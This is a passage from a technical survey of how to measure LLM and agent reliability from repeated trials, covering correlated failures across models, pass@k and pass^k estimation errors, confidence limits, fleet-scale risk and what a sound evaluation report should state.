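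Using different agent products reduced the overlap in failures a little. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of same-product pairs and 55% of different-product pairs. Each configuration produced only one program, so the experiment did not measure how much sampling alone would make two programs from the same configuration differ.

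### Changing the model or sampling again

Probability theory favours changing the model, as long as the second model is not much weaker than the first. For two models with failure probabilities pA(x) and pB(x), whose runs are independent given the input, the probability of joint failure can be written as

E[pA(x)pB(x)] = ½E[pA(x)²] + ½E[pB(x)²] − ½E[(pA(x) − pB(x))²]

One copy of model A and one copy of model B fail together no more often than the average of the rates for two copies of A and two copies of B, because the square of the difference between the models' failure probabilities on an input cannot be negative. If two copies of A fail together as often as two copies of B, mixing the models cannot increase the rate of joint failure, and it reduces that rate more when the models fail on different inputs.

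*LLMs as a Jury* (Ning Liu, 2026) found that errors were less correlated between model families than between samples of one model, but most of the correlation remained. The correlation was 0.68 between samples of one model, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between models of different families. At these levels, four samples of one model are worth 1.3 independent votes, and single answers from four families are worth 1.7.

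The extra independence helped more in mathematics than these figures suggest, because wrong answers there can differ from one another. In one test, Qwen3-235B wrote twelve candidate answers to each problem. One method took a simple vote, choosing the most common candidate. The other had four models from different families each solve the problem once, and chose the answer most of them reached. On 674 olympiad problems, the simple vote was 65.4% accurate and the second method 72.6%. On 198 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark, the accuracies were 33.3% and 35.9%, a difference that could be chance. When Qwen3-235B rated its own twelve candidates instead, it did worse than the simple vote on both sets.

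These gains may not come from independence alone, because the other three models could have been better at some of the problems. Ning Liu repeated the test with a different model writing the candidates and also compared panels of matched accuracy. Those comparisons support independence as part of the explanation. The advantage also persisted with a panel of frontier models.

*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) measured how many real survey respondents a language model's predictions could replace. Averaging two runs of one model raised that number by 1% to 3%, and adding a typical second model raised it by no more than that. Pairing GPT and Claude models of similar strength raised it by 5% to 15%, although their errors had correlations of 0.68 to 0.81. On new polls, the best model alone was worth 49 respondents and all the models combined were worth 50. The combination would have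 been worth 331 if the models' errors had been independent.

Forecasts of real events show similar correlations. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. Some of this may come from unpredictable events, since even perfect forecasters share errors. If two forecasters both correctly give an event a 70% chance and it does not happen, both miss by the same amount. But the paper puts the usual correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, so unpredictable events are unlikely to explain all of it.

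Shared errors are especially damaging on multiple-choice questions, because there are few wrong answers to choose from. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting provided no way to identify which one.

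Choosing models that differ from one another can recover some of the loss. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared how 38 models answered open-ended prompts, using file compression to detect structural similarities between answers that differ in meaning. Models that were less alike by this measure shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. When panels of five models answered by majority vote, those chosen for diversity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable panels.

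On this evidence, using a different model usually makes errors more independent than sampling the same model again, but the gain in accuracy is often small and depends on finding a second model of similar strength. The benefit of switching models may also be shrinking. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites a finding by Goel and colleagues that the errors of different models become more correlated as the models become more capable.

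No combination of models can choose a right answer that none of them produces. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of 67 models, found that all the models tested on a set of competition mathematics problems failed on the same 5.2% of them. On each of 130 GPQA questions, at least one of the 52 models tested was right. Yet Ning Liu's four-model panel gained too little on GPQA to rule out chance. The obstacle there was recognising the right answer among the wrong ones, and a vote can do that only when the right answer is the most common.

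## What repeated trials can establish about reliability

Developers usually report reliability as one number, such as a success rate, a pass^k, or a count of runs without a failure. Runs on the same input tend to succeed or fail together, so the same number can support a strong claim or a very weak one, depending on how many different inputs the runs covered and how the evaluator calculated it.

### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

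Suppose an evaluator runs a task n times and c of the runs succeed. If k is no larger than n, the standard estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. With seven successes in ten runs, there are 120 ways to pick three runs. All three succeeded in 35 of these groups, so the estimate of pass^3 is 29%. All three failed in only one group, so the estimate of pass@3 is 99%. The benchmark score is the average of these estimates over tasks.

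Both estimators are unbiased, so over many repetitions of the test they average out to the true value. The estimate for a single task can still be far off. Milletarì and Kundu point out that a task with no successes gets an estimated pass@k of zero for every k, although its true success probability may be above zero.

The n runs must be separate attempts at the same task. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluators who instead set n to the number of test cases applied to a single program. If a model writes one program that passes 19 of 20 test cases, the formula then gives a pass@2 of 100%, even though the model's only attempt failed.

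### Two errors in calculating pass^k

A common shortcut estimates the chance of k successes in a row by raising the benchmark's average success rate to the power k. In τ-bench, GPT-4o completed 61% of single runs on retail tasks, and 0.61 to the eighth power is about 2%. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) reports a measured rate of 25% for eight successes in a row. The paper labels this figure "pass@8", but it must be pass^8, the chance that all eight runs succeed, because the chance of at least one success in eight runs can't be lower than the 61% for a single run.

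A less obvious error is to raise each task's observed success rate to the power k and then average the results. This accounts for differences between tasks, but the estimate is still too high on average. Milletarì and Kundu explain that the method amounts to drawing k runs with replacement from the observed runs, so one lucky success can count several times. Suppose a task has a true success probability of 90%, so its pass^20 is 12%. If the evaluator runs it 20 times and raises the observed rate to the power 20, the estimate averages 26%. The bias is smaller when k is small compared with the number of runs. For pass^5 on the same task, 20 runs give an average estimate of 62%, while the true value is 59%.

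Li and colleagues acknowledge using this biased formula for the Thinkingbox office tasks, where it gives GPT-5.2 a pass^20 of 11.75%. With 20 runs per task, the unbiased estimate is the share of tasks passed every time, which is 44 of 507, or 8.7%. The extra three percentage points come from tasks that the model failed at least once. For example, the biased formula counts a task passed 19 times out of 20 as 0.36 of a success, and one passed 18 times as 0.12.

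They chose the formula because the unbiased one gives zero for every task with fewer than k successes, and so barely separates weak models. Their reason is fair, but the choice of formula can change how models rank. Kimi-K3 has a higher published pass^20 than Claude Opus 4.6 (17.60% compared with 15.53%), yet it passed fewer tasks on every one of the 20 runs (68 compared with 70).

The published table also appears to mix the two formulas. Claude Opus 5's figure, 47.53%, is the share of tasks it passed every time (241 of 507). Every other model that passed any task 20 times has a figure higher than the share of tasks it always passed. Opus 5 therefore leads GPT-6 Astra by 0.6 percentage points in the table, but by 2.0 points when both are measured by that share.

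### Why more runs cannot replace more tasks

Milletarì and Kundu simulated an agent on 20 tasks, drawing each task's success probability uniformly between 0 and 1 and running each task 20 times. The agent succeeded in 48.25% of the 400 runs. Treating the runs as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of 43% to 53%. Grouping the runs by task gives a standard error of 7.3 percentage points and an interval of 34% to 63%.

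The smaller standard error would have been correct for 400 different tasks run once each. With only 20 tasks, a few easy or hard ones can shift the average a lot, and rerunning them doesn't correct for that. For tasks drawn in this way, the expected standard error is 0.112 with one run of each task and 0.068 with 20 runs. More runs of the same 20 tasks cannot bring it below 0.065.

These standard errors apply to predictions about other tasks of the same kind. For these 20 tasks alone, the standard error is 0.020. Pooling the runs therefore gives the wrong standard error in both cases. The same happened with the LeetCode problems in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, where the pooled intervals were too narrow for new problems but about twice as wide as they should be for the problems already tested.

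Repeating old tasks can still be worthwhile, because a new task with a dependable grader usually costs much more than another run. The same study derives the number of runs per task that gives the most precise average for a fixed budget. In terms of the failure correlation, it is

√( (1−ρ)/ρ × cost of a new task / cost of a run )

On its programming problems, running each problem a second time becomes worthwhile once a new problem costs about three and a half times as much as a run. Five runs per problem is best when a new problem costs about 88 times as much as a run.

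Evaluators also need at least two runs per task to estimate the correlation ρ. In the study, two or three runs on half the problems predicted ρ on the other half with an average error of about 0.1. That was almost as accurate as using all five runs, because most of the error came from the choice of problems.

### A clean record of 300 runs

Suppose an agent completes 300 test runs without a failure. If each run had its own input, drawn independently from those the agent will meet in use, every run had the same chance of failing, μ, regardless of the failure correlation. The chance of seeing no failures is (1−μ)^300, which falls below 5% once μ exceeds 0.99%. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the average failure rate is below about 1%. One failure in the 300 runs would raise this limit to about 1.6%.

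Now suppose the evaluator ran 10 inputs 30 times each, and the input alone decides whether a run fails. After the first run on each input, the other 29 add no information. The chance that no run fails is (1−μ)^10, so an evaluator who sees no failures can conclude only that fewer than about 26% of inputs cause failure.

The table gives the 95% limits for five ways of allocating 300 clean runs. The third column assumes that the input alone decides the outcome. The last column applies to a single tested input and does not need that assumption.

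| Inputs | Runs of each | Average failure rate across inputs is below | Failure probability on one tested input is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 1% | 95% |
| 100 | 3 | 3% | 63% |
| 30 | 10 | 9.5% | 26% |
| 10 | 30 | 26% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 300 | 95% | 1% |

The limits in the third column hold for any distribution of p(x), because for a given average failure rate, a test with no failures is most likely when each input either always fails or never does. If every input were equally likely to fail, the limit on the average would be below 1% for all five designs. But the evaluator can't tell which case applies, because a test with no failures doesn't show how failures cluster.

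The last column is the relevant one for an operator who will run the same job every night. A few runs per input are poor evidence here, because a prompt that produces a harmful answer 2% of the time will produce none in five runs about 90% of the time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports failure estimates that began near zero and stabilised only after a moderate number of runs per prompt. We would usually expect this pattern for a single prompt. The average estimate over many prompts should not rise systematically with more runs, although the share of prompts with at least one failure will rise.

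Developers who publish a result of zero do not always say what kind of test produced it. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined selected zero or near-zero results from several AI developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic counted tasks, each scored by pass@30. In its Gemini report, Google counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded, with more attempts for more complex challenges. None of these counts can be used as a number of independent trials. A bare "0%" is even less informative, since it could mean 0 failures in 20 runs or, after rounding, 4 in 1,000.

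Very large tests have the same limitation. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) evaluated each model a million times on each of several templates for school mathematics problems. When a model never failed on a template, the upper limit on its failure rate was 0.00053%, but that limit applies only to problems generated from that template. A claim about school mathematics in general depends more on the number of templates than on the number of evaluations per template.

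### A fleet of 10,000 copies

Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of an agent that fails 0.1% of the time on average. If each copy works on its own input, drawn independently of the others, about 10 copies fail, and the number falls between 4 and 17 more than 95% of the time.

If all 10,000 copies receive the same input and the input determines the outcome, either all of them fail or none do. If they all fail on one input in 1,000, the average is still 10 failures per input, so a reader who sees only the average cannot tell this fleet from the first.

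With some sampling noise, a bad input makes only part of the fleet fail. If 2 inputs in 1,000 make each copy fail half the time and the rest cause no failures, the average failure rate is again 0.1% and ρ is 0.5. Each bad input then makes about 5,000 copies fail. Even a ρ of 0.01 raises the standard deviation of the number of failures on a shared input from about 3 under independence to about 32.

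Suppose the fleet gets one new shared input each day, such as an updated policy document, and that input alone determines whether all the copies fail. After 300 days without a failure, the company has 3 million successful runs but has tested only 300 inputs, so it can conclude only that fewer than about 1% of such updates will make the fleet fail. If one update in 1,000 causes a failure, there is still a 74% chance of seeing none in 300 days. The company can reduce the damage by giving each update to one copy first, if it can recognise a failure before the other 9,999 start.

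*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) treats each run as an independent trial and uses the measured failure rate to estimate how many failures to expect in sustained operation. Dependence between runs does not change that expected number, as long as the test prompts resemble those in use. However, it does change the margin of error and the number of failures to expect on the worst day, so assuming independence is unsafe when estimating either.

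### Naming the expected inputs

Each of these limits holds only for inputs like those in the test. Software engineers describe expected use with an operational profile, which lists the kinds of input a system will receive and how often each will occur. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's reliability as the probability that it will complete a stated number of future tasks without failure under a given operational profile. The paper's method estimates a failure rate for each type of task, such as Python programming, and weights each rate by how often that type occurs.

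The mix of tasks can change which model is more reliable. On Thinkingbox, Claude Opus 5 passed 80.7% of its runs on retail tasks and 50.0% on hotel bookings, while GPT-5.4 passed 76.3% and 68.1%. If 90% of a company's requests were retail and 10% were bookings, Opus 5 would succeed 77.6% of the time and GPT-5.4 75.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. With the proportions reversed, Opus 5 would succeed 53.0% of the time and GPT-5.4 68.9%. A company could not learn this from the models' overall scores, which differ by about one point. Li and colleagues do not claim that their tasks represent business work in general.

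Defining reliability in terms of future tasks also makes the weakness of a small test easier to see. After the 300 runs without a failure, the chance that the next 100 tasks, all with new inputs, also go without one depends partly on what the evaluator believed beforehand. If every failure rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely, the chance is 75% when the 300 runs used separate inputs. A standard alternative that puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100% gives 87%. If the runs instead used 10 inputs 30 times each, and the input fixed the outcome, the chances are 10% and 30%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate results for a set of starting beliefs and report the range.

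Their model assumes that tasks are independent draws from the profile and that each starts in a fresh session. They say it does not apply to agents whose memory or tools carry effects from one task to the next.

Many benchmarks are built from tasks chosen for their difficulty, which makes them better at finding faults than at estimating how often users will encounter one. Zhao illustrates the difference with a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing a hundred such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many. Evaluators can still estimate reliability from a test weighted towards hard inputs if they know how often each input occurs in use and reweight the results accordingly.

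### Extrapolating beyond the number of runs

An evaluator with 20 runs per task may want to know how often 100 runs in a row would all succeed. The standard estimators do not apply to streaks longer than the number of runs observed, so any single estimate requires an assumption about how the probability of success is distributed across tasks.

An agent can have the same test record on two inputs but very different reliability over many more runs. Suppose it never fails on one input and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each run of another. It will pass 16 test runs on the second input 98% of the time, so the test will rarely reveal a difference. Over 1,000 runs, it will always succeed on the first input but has only a 37% chance of succeeding every time on the second. The result at large k therefore depends on how many inputs with clean records have a small failure probability, which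 the test can't measure.

Adding more tasks does not solve this problem. In *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, Singh and Singh (2026) proved that n runs per task determine the averages of p(x), p(x)² and so on up to p(x)^n, and in general nothing more, even with unlimited tasks. With two runs per task, an evaluator can learn μ and ρ. But two of the earlier systems had the same μ (0.1) and ρ (0.47), and one failed ten times in a row on 0.03% of inputs while the other did so on 5%.

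Singh and Singh measured the gap using data from *Large Language Monkeys*, which include 10,000 attempts at each problem. They calculated the range of values that 16 attempts per problem would allow for the chance of failing all of 1,000 attempts. For Llama-3-70B on competition mathematics, the highest value was more than 2,600 times the lowest. The smallest ratio among the four cases they studied was 1.5. With 64 attempts per problem, the range for mathematics narrowed to about 3%. More attempts can therefore settle the question, but the number needed depends on the model and the problems.

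These results concern repeated failure, but the same mathematics applies to repeated success. One of their formulas implies that if a share s of tasks passes all n runs, then pass^k for a larger k lies between s^(k/n) and s. Claude Opus 5 passed 47.5% of the office tasks in all 20 runs, so its pass^100 could be from 2.4% to 47.5%, even before allowing for the limited number of tasks. The full distribution of scores would narrow this range, but not to a single value.

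Researchers who want a single forecast usually fit a curve. Levi (2025), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, assumes that failure probabilities across problems follow a two-parameter beta distribution. For large k, the chance that all k attempts fail is then proportional to k^(−β), where a small β means that nearly every attempt fails on many problems. Levi found β around 0.35 for three small models on mathematics problems. At that value, doubling the attempts reduces the probability of joint failure by only 22%. If every problem were equally hard, doubling the attempts would square that probability.

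A curve that fits well within the tested range can still be wrong beyond it. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling* (2025) found that standard ways of fitting such curves have statistical flaws that make predictions less accurate, especially with limited data. Singh and Singh fitted a beta distribution to simulated 16-run and 64-run tests based on the same data. Under one way of treating problems with extreme results, the fitted distribution underestimated the chance of failing 1,000 times in a row on one set of school mathematics problems by a factor of at least 85. Levi also shows that a different model, in which the attempts are correlated, fits the measured curves about as well, so a good fit does not establish why the failures are correlated.

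### What a sound report states

A reader needs to know where the inputs came from, how many there were and how the evaluator selected them. If the test used several wordings of each task, the evaluator should list the wordings separately from the tasks. A hundred tasks with three wordings each are not 300 independent inputs, because a task that is hard in one wording is often hard in the others.

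The report should also give the number of runs per input and the settings, including the exact model version, the temperature and any limit on output length. It should include the settings of any second model that plays the user or grades the work. These details can vary within a single study. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* aimed to test every model with the same settings, but some providers did not accept all of them, and 20 requests to GPT-4.1 had half the intended output limit. The paper lists these differences, so readers can judge which comparisons they affect.

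Evaluators should report what they reset between runs and what happened to runs that never finished. Khanal and colleagues gave each run a fresh copy of its files, but in their pilot, three models on free accounts reached their daily quota after the short tasks and before the long ones. Counting only completed runs inflated these models' success rates by up to 15%, so Khanal and colleagues excluded the affected results and switched to paid models for the main study.

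The most useful figures to report are the number of successes and the number of runs for each task. With these, a reader can calculate ρ, apply the unbiased estimators for any k up to n, and work out a margin of error that treats each task's runs as a group. For GPT-5.2, a short statement based on such counts might read: "The model attempted each of 507 synthetic office tasks 20 times, at temperature 1 and from a restored database each time. It passed 46.3% of runs, with a 95% interval of 43.1% to 49.4% for tasks of the same kind. It passed all 20 runs on 44 tasks and none on 77."

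Counting successes for each task also shows changes that an average hides. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on office work, its success rate on the bank's internal support tasks rose by 14.5 percentage points. Milletarì and Kundu compared the two versions task by task and found that the success rate rose on 69 of the 104 tasks, fell on 28 and stayed the same on 7. Some of the declines are probably due to chance, since each rate comes from only 20 runs. But the new version could still be worse for an operator whose work is mainly tasks like those 28.
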